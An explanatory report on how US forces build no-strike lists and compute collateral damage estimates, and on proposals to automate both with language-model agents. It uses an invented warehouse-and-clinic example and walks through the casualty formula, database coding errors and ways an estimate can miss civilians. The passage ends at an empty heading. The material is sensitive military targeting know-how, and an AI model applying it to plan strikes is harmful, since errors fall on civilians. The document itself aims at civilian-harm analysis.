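# Automating collateral damage estimates and no-strike list checks in AI-assisted targeting

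## The two checks and the law behind them

Before a planned strike, US military staffs run two checks. They compare the target with lists of places that US forces may not attack, or may attack only under stated conditions. Analysts also estimate the harm the strike may do to civilians and civilian objects, a process called collateral damage estimation (CDE). Software has done parts of this work for about two decades, and developers now propose using language-model agents, which run on the same kind of model as a chatbot, to do more of it.

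In a hypothetical case, an armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town, with a clinic 120 metres to the north and a row of houses along the street to the east. The officer who must approve or refuse a strike on the warehouse needs the checks to help settle four questions. Is this the building the intelligence describes? Does law or policy protect it, or anything inside it? Who else would the strike hurt? Would that harm be excessive, given what the strike would gain?

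The list check helps answer the second question, and the damage estimate helps answer the third. The first is a matter of positive identification (PID), the confirmation that the object to be struck is the intended target. PID is mostly done by people other than the collateral damage estimation (CDE) analyst, so the analyst can produce a faultless estimate for the wrong building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the fullest official account open to the public, reworded the method's opening question to reflect that PID is not primarily the CDE analyst's job.

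The commander still answers the fourth question. CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint centre for concepts and doctrine, presents its estimation method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". In the US method, too, the analyst supplies an estimate and a commander weighs it against the military gain.

### Three legal duties

Most states take the relevant rules from Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed but never ratified it, so it does not bind US forces as a treaty. US governments accept the three core duties as customary law, which binds states through their common practice, but they interpret some of the terms differently. These differences affect what goes on a no-strike list and whom an analyst counts in a collateral damage estimate.

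The first rule is distinction. Under Article 48, forces may direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object counts as one only if it contributes effectively to military action, because of what it is, where it stands, or how someone uses it or plans to use it. Destroying or capturing it must also offer a definite military advantage. The US reading is wider. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe protected objects as those that do not contribute to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". The term "war-sustaining" is contentious. An oil refinery whose exports pay for an army sustains a war without taking part in it, and many states, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross, would call it civilian for that reason alone. Two allies using the same software and map could therefore need different no-strike lists.

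Under Article 52(3), a place such as a house or school is presumed civilian when its use is in doubt. The US Defense Department long declined to accept such a presumption as customary law. In July 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume civilian status unless the information available to them indicates a military objective.

Under the duty to take feasible precautions in Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible, given the information reasonably available at the time and both humanitarian and military considerations. What is feasible therefore depends on the tools available. A full search of the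 lists may not be feasible if an analyst needs an hour to do it and the crew has ten minutes, but if software can do it in four seconds, skipping it would be hard to justify.

The proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States accepts the rule. Neither the treaty nor the US instruction sets a number for "excessive". Commands have used casualty thresholds, but these determine who must approve a strike rather than whether it is lawful.

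Who counts as a civilian in the casualty estimate is also partly a US choice. In the 2015 edition of their instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat voluntary human shields as direct participants in hostilities, and analysts leave them out of the estimate. Analysts count people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into acting as shields, and people whose status is unknown, unless planners can remove the risk to them. The Red Cross takes a narrower view of when a voluntary shield loses protection. Sensors can't show whether a person on a roof came willingly. As an aid, the instruction suggests "pattern of life" analysis, which means watching a place long enough to learn who comes and goes.

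### Where the checks fall in the targeting cycle

US joint doctrine divides targeting into six phases. First, a commander sets objectives. Second, staff develop targets by studying candidates, testing the intelligence behind them and validating them. Validation means confirming that each target fits the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when and how a force may fire). Third, analysts match possible weapons to each target. Fourth, the commander decides what to strike and assigns forces. Fifth, those forces plan and carry out the mission. Sixth, assessment of the results informs the next round of targeting.

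The list check belongs mainly to target development, because a protected site should be ruled out before anyone considers a weapon. The damage estimate belongs mainly to the third phase, since the harm depends on the weapon as well as the place. Both checks happen again during execution, because displaced families may have moved into the houses to the east since the last check. The final phase uses a different standard of evidence from the estimate. For its report on 2025, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, counted civilian casualties that it judged more likely than not to have occurred.

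That describes deliberate targeting, in which staff have days or weeks to plan a strike. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff found too late, or did not select in time, for the planned cycle, such as a launcher that has just left its shelter. The same steps then have to fit inside the execution phase, sometimes within minutes. US doctrine divides this compressed version into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Both checks fall mainly in the fourth step, before anyone fires.

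The duty to check still applies when time is short. For dynamic targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff required in 2015 that staff check each lawful target against the no-strike list, to make sure it is not a protected entity, and perform CDE and mitigation "as necessary". In practice, much depends on how staff interpret "as necessary". Both the case for automation and the worry about it are strongest in dynamic targeting, because staff have the least time to search and the least time to question what the software returns.

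### Three lists

The joint target list (JTL) holds the validated military targets for an operation. The restricted target list (RTL) holds valid military targets that forces may strike only under stated limits or with higher approval. A command might restrict a telephone exchange because its own intelligence officers are listening to its calls, or a fuel depot because a fire would pollute a river. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an RTL entry identifies the target, the restriction, the reason for it, who requested it, and who can approve an attack.

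The no-strike list (NSL) contains no-strike entities, which are sites, people or objects that law or policy protects from attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Each combatant command, one of the large headquarters that run US operations, continuously maintains an NSL for its area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the restricted target list (RTL) stay "separate and distinct" from it. If a warehouse is on the RTL, the planner must meet the listed conditions or ask for approval. If it is on the NSL, the strike cannot go ahead unless the warehouse's protected status changes.

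An entity's protected status can change. In the 2015 edition's example, a school where fighters store weapons forfeits its protection and becomes a lawful target. The Geneva Conventions add a step for hospitals, whose protection may cease only after the other side has ignored a warning that, where appropriate, gives a reasonable time limit. The command must take an entity off the NSL before striking it. Places that serve both soldiers and civilians, as power stations often do, are dual-use targets. They are valid military targets, but any civilians inside still count as civilian casualties in the estimate.

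The no-strike list and the law do not cover exactly the same sites. Some entries are there for policy reasons, such as avoiding damage to relations with coalition partners or local people, so a match does not always mean that an attack would be illegal. Omissions from the list are more dangerous, because the law protects the clinic north of the warehouse whether or not anyone has entered it in a database. A search that returns nothing shows only that the list had no matching entry.

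Deconfliction means comparing a planned strike with lists and locations to find conflicts beforehand, and much of it seems well suited to a computer. The 2015 edition requires commands to verify that nothing on the NSL is also on the JTL or RTL, and to compare the lists again whenever one of them changes. A program could get this comparison wrong when a protected site lies inside a military target. If a clinic is on an army base, for example, the base goes on the JTL and the clinic on the NSL. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that the two entries may share an identification number and differ only in their category code, a suffix and often the name. A program that matched on the number alone would report a conflict where none exists or, if it were set to ignore such duplicates, could miss the clinic.

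### Fixed rules and agents

A conventional program for the list check follows rules that a programmer wrote. It takes the warehouse's coordinates and displays every NSL entry within a set distance. Given the same coordinates and list, it always returns the same answer. Engineers can read the rule and test it at the edges, for instance with one clinic a metre inside the limit and another a metre outside. But the program searches only the list, so it misses a clinic that appears only in an aid worker's email.

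A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. A language-model agent is a language model that can use software tools. It plans steps, calls the tools and acts on their results with limited human prompting. Given the warehouse strike, an agent might query the NSL, search recent messages, find the aid worker's email, work out coordinates from the street name in it, query a map and write a summary for the approving officer. No programmer fixed that order, so if the request were worded slightly differently on another run, the agent might never open the messages.

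In a chain of agents, one agent's output becomes the next one's input. A first agent might gather nearby sites, a second run the estimate and a third draft the approval papers. If the first leaves the clinic out of its summary, the second calculates correctly from incomplete facts, and the third writes a clear and confident paper. Suppose each of four agents handles its step correctly 98% of the time, errors are independent and nobody catches them. The chain is then right about 92% of the time (0.98 to the fourth power). Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Agents built on the same model may miss the same things, so adding another as a checker may help less than the arithmetic suggests.

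Engineers can also combine the two designs by giving an agent the fixed-rule search as one of its tools, and they can force the agent to call it on every run.

### Which edition of the rules

CJCSI 3160.01, an instruction of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, governs both checks. Before 2009, a manual covered damage estimation and a separate instruction covered no-strike policy, both last issued in 2007. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) merged them. Five later editions are known.

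| Edition | Date | Public text |
|---|---|---|
| 3160.01 | 13 February 2009 | Yes, through the American Civil Liberties Union |
| 3160.01A | 12 October 2012 | Not established |
| 3160.01B | 11 December 2015 | Yes, in the Defense Department's freedom-of-information reading room |
| 3160.01C | Between B and D | None known; classified, according to the trade press |
| 3160.01D | May 2021 | None known |
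| 3160.01E | 31 July 2024 | None known |

Defense Daily described the C edition as classified. The evidence for the E edition is a footnote in the Joint Targeting School's syllabus for the course that qualifies US analysts, *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (August 2026).

The letters matter because details change between editions. Under both public texts, the imagery behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old. The 2009 edition extended the limit to 180 days if there were no indications of change in the area, a rule a program could apply by itself. By 2015, the joint force commander or a formally designated representative had to grant that extension. The 2024 edition's requirements are not public. The general framework has probably survived, since the Joint Targeting School still teaches a no-strike process and a five-level estimate under almost the same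 headings as in 2015, but any finer detail describes the 2015 edition.

The same syllabus suggests that the military ranks automation below manual skill. Students work through the levels in practical exercises and sit a practical examination, which lasts 90 minutes with an electronic worksheet or 105 minutes with a calculator. After the exams they get an hour's introduction to an accredited automated program, on which they are not tested. The school qualifies people who can do the estimate themselves, but in a headquarters with hundreds of targets and an automated tool, they may spend most of their time reading results they did not work out, most of which will probably show no problem. The risk is automation bias, psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. However, software can run the search on every target at any hour, which no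 staff of analysts has managed. The question is whether automated checks become more dependable than the human work they replace, or become formalities in approving a strike.

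## How a no-strike list is built and kept current

Suppose an aid group opened the clinic north of the warehouse last month, and no US database contains it yet. Enclosure C of the 2015 instruction sets out how the clinic gets onto the no-strike list. Someone nominates it, an analyst gives it a function code, an intelligence centre verifies the record, and the combatant command approves the entry and distributes the updated list to its forces.

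The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect nominations to the no-strike list from military units, intelligence agencies, allies and civilian departments, and they warn commands that information will also arrive by fax, phone, email and personal visit. Each geographic command should have a single no-strike coordinator to manage these submissions. A full nomination for the clinic would give its name, its coordinates and their accuracy, the outline of the building, the number of staff, their working hours, and how long the aid group expects to stay.

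### Function codes and the first list

These details go into the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs. MIDB is the main US store of information about foreign installations, forces and infrastructure, so it lists both military targets and protected sites. Staff with access submit nominations through a web portal. An aid group without access has to give the details to a coordinator, who enters them.

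Each facility in MIDB has a five-digit function code, known as a category code. The code determines which intelligence centre receives the nomination, so a wrong code can send the clinic's nomination to analysts who specialise in something else. The code also determines whether the site falls into Category I, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff use for the most sensitive sites, or Category II, which covers the rest.

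| Category | Kind of site | Example | Function code |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Medical facilities | Medical clinic | 43420 |
| I | Public education | Grammar or secondary school | 49610 |
| I | Religious and cultural sites | Mosque | 77612 |
| I | Sites whose destruction could cause pollution | Nuclear power plant | 42140 |
| II | Housing | Apartment complex | 49720 |
| II | Meeting places | Stadium | 46230 |
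| II | Public utilities | Gas-turbine power plant | 42120 |
| II | Food storage | Grain elevator | 18212 |

Category I also covers embassies, refugee camps, prisons, dams, and the premises of the United Nations and aid groups. Category II is less sensitive, but the houses east of the warehouse are still civilian and planners still have to account for them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worded the 2015 edition loosely here, writing that a Category II site may lose its protective status depending on dual use "and/or" on whether the military advantage outweighs legal and policy concerns. Read literally, a large enough advantage would be enough on its own, but Article 52(2) also requires the site to make an effective contribution to military action.

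To start a list for a country, staff query MIDB for a core set of codes. For example, 434XX returns every medical facility and 496XX returns every civilian school. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the result "rudimentary", and commands can add other codes to suit the operation. The core set is similar to Category I but does not match it exactly. Its water supply code, 431XX, also returns water towers, which are in Category II, and the set omits astronaut training centres, which are in Category I. The core query does not return ordinary houses.

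This kind of query matches digits, so one mistyped digit can hide a site. If a clerk enters 43220 instead of 43420, the database lists a clinic as a solid-waste plant, which is in Category II and outside the core set. Entering 49710 instead of 49610 lists a school as a hotel, with the same result. Both buildings are still in the database, but anyone relying on the core query will miss them.

A code can also go out of date. A barracks that becomes a school keeps its military code until someone changes the record. In February 2026 a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, that US intelligence still described as a naval facility, according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by the Los Angeles Times.

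### Verification and early entries

The centre responsible for medical sites must approve the clinic's nomination, which includes checking that the code is right. The Defense Intelligence Agency supervises this work, and both the agency and the command look for errors in the records. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list four kinds:

- **Inaccurate city-centre coordinates.** If a record places the clinic in the middle of town, a search around the warehouse on the edge of town will miss it.
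- **Several identification numbers or names for one site.** The clinic might appear once under the aid group's name and once under the street's. An analyst who corrects one record may leave the other wrong.
- **Identification numbers that do not match the names.** If the clinic's name is attached to the warehouse's number, a decision about one building can end up applying to the other.
- **Wrong function codes or suffixes.** A wrong suffix could make a clinic on an army base harder to tell from the base itself.

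A program could find some of these errors, such as two records with locations a few metres apart, or the word "clinic" next to a code for a barracks. But it couldn't detect from the record alone that the aid group moved out last week.

A strike might come before staff can verify a site, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff let a command add an unverified site to the list at its discretion, and call an early addition "prudent" if the site is at risk. A missing entry may lead to patients being killed, which is far worse than the delay a needless entry may cause while someone checks a building. Staff must still try to identify and locate the site as soon as possible. If doubtful entries pile up, planners may start to take them less seriously.

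### Why a point is not enough

Suppose the centre of the clinic is 120 metres from the warehouse and the building is 50 metres long, with one end facing the warehouse. Its nearest wall is then 95 metres away. If planners search for protected sites within 100 metres, a record with only a centre point will not appear, but a record with an outline will. (All these distances are invented.)

In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff described an accurate outline of each facility as the ideal. In the 2015 edition, they require a centre point and corner points for each facility, located as accurately as a military target. They consider imagery at 5-metre or 10-metre resolution too coarse for automated estimates, which depend on accurate plots. A protected site inside a military base needs its own outline, and planners must assume that it serves a protected purpose unless someone confirms otherwise.

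The 2015 edition requires a no-strike list to include a coordinate and the method used to derive it, but not an outline. A unit that receives only the required minimum could see the clinic as a dot, even if MIDB holds its exact shape.

Some places also get much more attention than others. If there is a target list, the Joint Chiefs of Staff use it to decide where analysts should look first for protected sites. If there is no list or other defined area of interest, analysts work through cities in order of importance and size, starting with the national capital and ending with towns of 20,000 people or fewer. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs warned that countries outside the intelligence priorities might get less detailed records.

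Neglected records can take a long time to update. In the mid-2010s, some US targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, according to a former senior intelligence official cited in the Los Angeles Times article. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. A similar effort for North Korea began in 2017 and covered several thousand outdated targets. Updating the critical ones took more than a year.

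### Approval and distribution

Before approving the list, a command should consult its lawyers, civil affairs officers, coalition liaisons and other government agencies. The combatant commander is responsible for approval, though commands differ in who gives it. Later reviews may cover only additions and deletions, because staff have already verified the original entries. This saves a lot of work, but it works only if correct entries stay correct. If a clinic moves across town and nobody reports it, the list still places the clinic in a building that is now empty, and a review limited to additions and deletions won't catch the error.

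MIDB is also the main way to distribute the list. Commanders must pass the list down to every level, and units without a connection, including some coalition forces, may receive it by email, web posting or military message. Staff can display it as a map overlay in the software they use to manage strikes. A copy made on Monday will lack a clinic that the command adds on Tuesday, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff require a check against the latest list before an attack.

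### When a site loses its protection

Now suppose fighters move the rockets from the warehouse into the clinic and ignore any warning the law requires. Even then, only the combatant commander or a designated representative may change the clinic's status on the list, unless a higher authority has ruled otherwise. The command must document the date, time and reason for the change. Before striking, it must also move the clinic's identification number from the no-strike list to the joint or restricted target list.

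When a former clinic is put to hostile use, an analyst creates a second record for it in MIDB with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "hostile" function code. The original record keeps its medical code, so the two together show what the building used to be. While the hostile code is in effect, the command has the option of striking the building. If the clinic still treats patients, it may be a dual-use target. In that case the analyst notes the dual use in a remark and the building keeps its medical code, so a search by code alone would not show that its status has changed.

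Two exceptions for urgent cases allow forces to attack a site before it appears on the joint target list, subject to the rules of engagement. The first applies when intelligence confirms that fighters are using the site for a military purpose and the strike is time-sensitive. The second applies when troops are taking fire from the site. The first exception is riskier for a clinic because it depends on an interpretation of intelligence made in a hurry, with fewer people in a position to object.

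A national intelligence centre must make some changes to the record. When time is short, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend that the command speak to the centre first, then confirm in writing and submit a formal request. The database may therefore not yet show a decision that officers have already made by phone.

After a site becomes a target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodic reviews of the intelligence. If the site shows no sign of returning to its original function after 12 months, the command should work with analysts to remove the protected record and leave only the military one. Analysts should keep reviewing the site, but removing the protected record still makes a later mistake easier. If fighters leave a clinic in the fourteenth month and an aid group reopens it, the law protects it again, but a search for medical codes will not find it until someone restores the record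 or creates a new one.

### What aid groups report

Aid groups often know about a clinic before intelligence analysts do. In several wars, the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs has run a notification system to pass this knowledge on. An organisation submits the coordinates of its premises, or the route and timing of a convoy, and the UN office forwards them to the armed forces concerned. Participation is voluntary, so the system covers only the sites and convoys that organisations choose to report.

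A notification becomes an entry on the US no-strike list only after someone at the command turns it into a MIDB record, and that record then has to reach the people who carry out strikes. Médecins Sans Frontières had given US forces the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, before a US aircraft attacked it in October 2015. Convoys are even harder to list because their positions go out of date within minutes.

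Some aid groups also hesitate to share their coordinates. In Syria, medical organisations feared that attackers would use them to find their facilities. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General set up a board of inquiry into attacks in the north-west, including attacks on sites whose coordinates aid groups had shared through the UN.

The clinic's legal protection does not depend on any of this. Article 12 of Additional Protocol I invites the parties to a conflict to tell each other where their fixed medical units are, but failure to do so does not release the other side from its duties. The general protection of civilian objects does not require notification either. Notification can still affect how others judge an attack, because a command that has the clinic's coordinates can hardly argue that the information was not reasonably available.

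Commands can also look for this information themselves. Hunke, Shiel and Voss (2024), in *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)*, found that the Defense Department had created "civilian environment teams" at combatant commands. These teams analyse and produce intelligence on the civilian environment. Local knowledge could reach the no-strike list through them, provided someone uses their work to correct the records.

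### The slow replacement of MIDB

MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter information by hand. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the database as "unable to meet current needs". By then the Defense Intelligence Agency was working on a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). The agency designed it as a cloud-based database that takes in intelligence from many sources, with software to help analysts interpret it.

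The completion date for MARS has moved several times. In November 2023 the agency's director expected full operation in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2023). By October 2024 officials had delayed it by about a year (Defense One, 2024). By July 2025 programme head Katherine Bukolt expected MARS to be fully operational in early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. She told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that analysts could then do all their work in MARS and the agency could retire MIDB.

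As of June 2026, both systems were in use and the full transition was years behind schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times article. The Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April, and the revised document, which is not public, still named MIDB as the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists.

A newer database will help only if analysts' observations reach it. People who know the systems told Bloomberg that at least two of the tools analysts use to comment on imagery have historically not been connected to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times article. An analyst could record in one of those tools that a building has become a clinic, and the official record would stay unchanged.

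## How the US collateral damage estimate is worked out

The US joint standard for estimating harm to civilians is the collateral damage methodology (CDM). In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff boil it down to five questions, which someone has to answer before any attack:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
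3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably injure or kill?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher level of command?

According to a footnote in the instruction, feedback from operations indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from getting the first question wrong and misidentifying the target.

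The analyst works through the questions in five levels. Level 1 covers the first two questions, levels 2 to 4 cover the third, and level 5 covers the fourth and the part of the fifth about higher approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave out the other part, about excessive harm, when they list the questions that level 5 answers. No level contains a test for excessive harm, so that judgment stays with the commander.

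### The radius and the hazard area

Levels 1 to 4 use the same test. The analyst looks up a distance, called the collateral effects radius, and measures it outwards from the target to mark the collateral hazard area. If this area contains no civilian objects, the result is "low" and the analysis can usually stop, provided the strike keeps to that level's restrictions. Otherwise, the result is "high" and the analyst normally moves to the next level. An object exactly on the boundary counts as outside.

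An analyst can measure the hazard area from the edge of the building or from an aimpoint, the exact spot the weapon should hit. Measuring from the edge gives a larger area, which suits early planning, before anyone has chosen an aimpoint.

The radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with an allowance for error. One part of the error is how far weapons tend to land from the aimpoint. The other is how far the recorded position of the target may be from its true position. For each, the Joint Chiefs of Staff use the distance that covers 90% of cases, and they combine the two as the root of the sum of their squares:

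Total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

For example, hypothetical errors of 6 and 8 metres combine to give a total of 10 metres. The tables then round the radius up to make it simpler to use and more cautious. But a 90% figure leaves out the worst 10% of cases, in which the weapon lands further away or the recorded position is further off.

A technical group that serves all the US armed forces produces the radius tables every year and keeps them on a classified network, so outsiders can follow the method but can't reproduce a real estimate.

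### What "low" means

Each radius marks the distance at which the risk drops below a set limit. At levels 1 to 3, the limit is a 10% probability of serious wounds to a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. The reference person is a soldier, so the limit may not fit a child or a hospital patient well.

The level 4 limit concerns buildings, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff define it in two different ways. In one passage they set it at less than 1% "fractional structural damage" from blast, meaning the share of a building that is damaged, and in another at a less than 1% probability of such damage. Anyone checking the tables would need to know which is right, though an analyst reading a radius from one would not.

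A strike with a low result can therefore still hurt people. Suppose ten people are standing just outside a level 3 hazard area, each with a 9% chance of a serious wound. The result is low, but such a strike would seriously wound 0.9 of them on average. A summary can easily leave out this risk. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides on the earlier edition, includes a chart with "NO" beside casualties for levels 1 to 4 and "YES" only for level 5. An officer who had seen only that chart could reasonably conclude that a low result means no casualties.

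### Level 1 in eight steps

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 the most important and complex step, because every later level depends on what the analyst finds there. The last column of this table shows which steps need measurement and which need judgement.

| Step | What the analyst does | Measurement or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Positive identification | Confirms that the responsible staff have identified the target | Judgement, mostly by others |
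| 2. Target outline | Records the target's location, draws its outline and works out what each part is for | Measurement of the outline, judgement of the function |
| 3. Authority to attack | Confirms that this is a valid military target under the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance | Judgement |
| 4. Dual use | Decides whether the target also serves civilians | Judgement |
| 5. Hazard area | Draws the level 1 radius around the target | Measurement |
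| 6. Civilian objects and human shields | Searches the hazard area and identifies what is in it | Measurement of distance, judgement of function |
| 7. Plume hazard | Looks for anything that could release chemical, biological or radioactive material | Judgement, then modelling by specialists |
| 8. Health and environmental hazard | Looks for anything that could cause flooding, uncontrollable fire or lasting contamination | Judgement, then modelling by specialists |

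Only the fifth step consists entirely of measurement. The analysis stops if the first or third step fails. A dual-use target goes on to a casualty estimate at level 5, no matter how far it is from other buildings.

In step 6, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to search the imagery for civilian objects that are not on the no-strike list. They may find the unlisted clinic north of the warehouse if they notice an ambulance or a queue at the door. They can dismiss a building only if it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a building with no roof, and not because it is small. Tents count as outdoor places because canvas gives little protection. Cemeteries count too, but irrigation ditches less than 3 metres wide do not.

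Steps 7 and 8 can each end in three ways. If the target is itself a hazard, such as a fertiliser plant, specialists model the release and the analyst adds the specialists' casualty figure at level 5. The same happens if the hazard is a neighbouring site and planners can't keep the weapon's effects away from it. If planners can keep the effects away, no modelling is required, but the analyst must put a warning on the graphic that goes to the commander, in case the weapon hits the site by mistake.

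From here on, all the radii, distances, densities and thresholds in the warehouse example are invented and correspond to no real weapon. The nearest wall of the clinic is 95 metres away. Two houses on the street to the east are 29 and 54 metres away, and the rest of the row starts at 70 metres. No civilians work in the warehouse. The level 1 radius, which covers almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory, is 800 metres. The clinic and all the houses are inside it, so the result is high. With a radius this large, a target in or near a town will rarely get a low result.

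### Levels 2 to 4

From level 2 onwards, analysts check whether the strike can be narrowed until nothing civilian is left in the hazard area. At level 2 they assume that the strike will use only precision-guided weapons, but they don't yet choose a particular one. They look again for civilian objects, this time within the largest radius for the general type of warhead. If the plan involves unguided weapons, they skip this level. In the warehouse example, with an invented radius of 400 metres, the estimate is still high.

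The level 3 estimate is for a particular warhead and the way it will detonate. A low result restricts the strike to that warhead or one with a smaller radius. The invented level 3 radius is 110 metres, so the clinic, at 95 metres, is still inside it. If the level 3 hazard area contains an outdoor civilian object, such as a market or a park, the target needs a level 5 casualty estimate whatever the level 4 result.

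At level 4 the analyst assumes that civilians are inside buildings because, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nobody can accurately predict where passers-by will be. The walls protect people from fragments, so the main danger is that the building will collapse on them. The radius at this level depends on how each neighbouring building is constructed. Analysts choose the closest match from a list of structure types or, if they can't tell, use an average value for "unknown". Later Joint Staff documents may have refined this method since the 2009 slides, but according to the 2015 edition, debris thrown out by a blast is a significant danger to civilians and its effects "have not been characterized".

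Analysts can also choose whether to measure against the nearest building, measure against the weakest one, or work out a separate hazard area for each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that using a weaker building can produce a higher casualty estimate later. Two careful analysts who choose differently can reach different numbers for the same street, even though the Joint Chiefs call the method "simple and repeatable". Because estimates can differ in this way, analysts must record their assumptions and tell the commander about them.

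The invented level 4 radius is 60 metres. The clinic and most of the row are now outside it, but the two nearest houses are still inside. The result is high again, so the analyst goes on to level 5.

Planners can limit a strike's effects by changing how the weapon detonates, the direction it comes from or the exact point it hits, and by taking account of walls or terrain that would shield civilians. The instruction calls this mitigation. A change that protects buildings may increase the danger to people outdoors. Each restriction can also make the strike more likely to fail or put the crew at greater risk, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe balancing the risks to the mission, friendly forces and civilians. If a crew arrives and finds it can't attack from the recommended direction, the command has to decide whether to drop the recommendation, replan the strike or call it off.

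If a target has several aimpoints, the worst result applies to the whole target. For example, a target with aimpoints rated 2 low, 3 low and 4 low is rated 4 low.

### Level 5: the casualty estimate

Level 5 is the only level at which "high" can be the final result. Here the analyst estimates a number of casualties for each affected building or outdoor place:

Casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

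The **affected area** is the building's length times its width times its number of floors times the fraction of the building inside the radius. Analysts estimate that fraction to the nearest 5%. They leave out buildings that are shielded from the weapon's effects.

The **population density** is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a table with separate columns for day, night and "episodic events" such as religious holidays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces these tables for the combatant commands. The public version has row headings but no figures. It has separate rows for upper- and middle-class homes in towns, lower-class homes and slums, and scattered rural homes, so the analyst has to judge how well off a family is before looking up how many people live there. Commands can replace the standard figures with better local information.

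The **casualty factor** is the share of those people likely to become casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for outdoor places inside the level 3 radius. For buildings, the analyst divides the applicable radius into an inner and an outer half. The factor is 1.0 if any part of the building is in the inner half and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer half. For a dual-use target, it is 1.0 for the part of the building within the weapon's reach.

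The analyst adds up the results, including any human shields who count as protected and any casualties estimated with the specialists' models, and rounds up to the next whole number. The total counts the dead and injured together, so an estimate of three could mean three deaths or three injuries.

Each of the two houses near the warehouse has two floors measuring 40 by 25 feet, for a total of 2,000 square feet. The first house is entirely inside the 60-metre radius and partly in its inner half, which ends at 30 metres. Half of the second house is in the outer half of the radius, and the rest is beyond it. The example uses an invented density of 1 person per 1,000 square feet by day and 3 by night.

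| House | Affected area (sq ft) | Casualty factor | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, at 29 metres | 2,000 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Second, at 54 metres | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Total before rounding | | | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| Casualty estimate | | | 3 | 7 |

The analyst compares these totals with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher approval. If the NCV is 5, the daytime estimate is below it and the night-time estimate is above it, so the result is "5 low" with the restriction "Day attack only". If every estimate were above the NCV, the result would be "5 high", and the decision would go to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated it.

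### Changing one input

In this example, the estimate more than doubles at night because more people are at home, though the weapon and buildings are the same. The result therefore depends heavily on how "day" is defined. If analysts can't make a responsible assessment of local habits, the default daytime runs from the start of morning nautical twilight to the end of evening nautical twilight, roughly from first light to last light. In midsummer, 4:30 a.m. can count as day. A program applying the default at that hour would use the daytime density and return 3 instead of 7, even though the family in the first house would still be asleep.

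A small error in position can have a similar effect. Suppose a corrected map puts the first house 31 metres from the warehouse instead of 29. The whole house is now in the outer half of the radius, so its casualty factor falls from 1.0 to 0.25. The night-time total drops from 6.75 to 2.25, which rounds up to 3, and the strike is no longer restricted to daytime, although the danger to the family has barely changed. A person looking at the map might notice how close the house is to the boundary, but someone who sees only the final number would not.

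Suppose the clinic vaccinates children every Tuesday morning, and families queue in a yard between 86 and 95 metres from the warehouse. The clinic building dropped out of the estimate at level 4, but the yard is outdoors, so the 110-metre level 3 radius applies to it. If the yard covers 3,000 square feet and holds 15 people per 1,000 square feet, the queue adds 45 casualties. Adding the daytime figure for the houses brings the total to 47.25, which rounds up to 48.

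If the analyst knows about the queue, the restriction becomes "Day attack only", except during the vaccinations. If nobody has recorded the queue, the daytime estimate stays at 3. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so rechecking it would not reveal the other 45 people. Someone has to watch the clinic on a Tuesday or ask the aid group to find out about them.

### What the method leaves out

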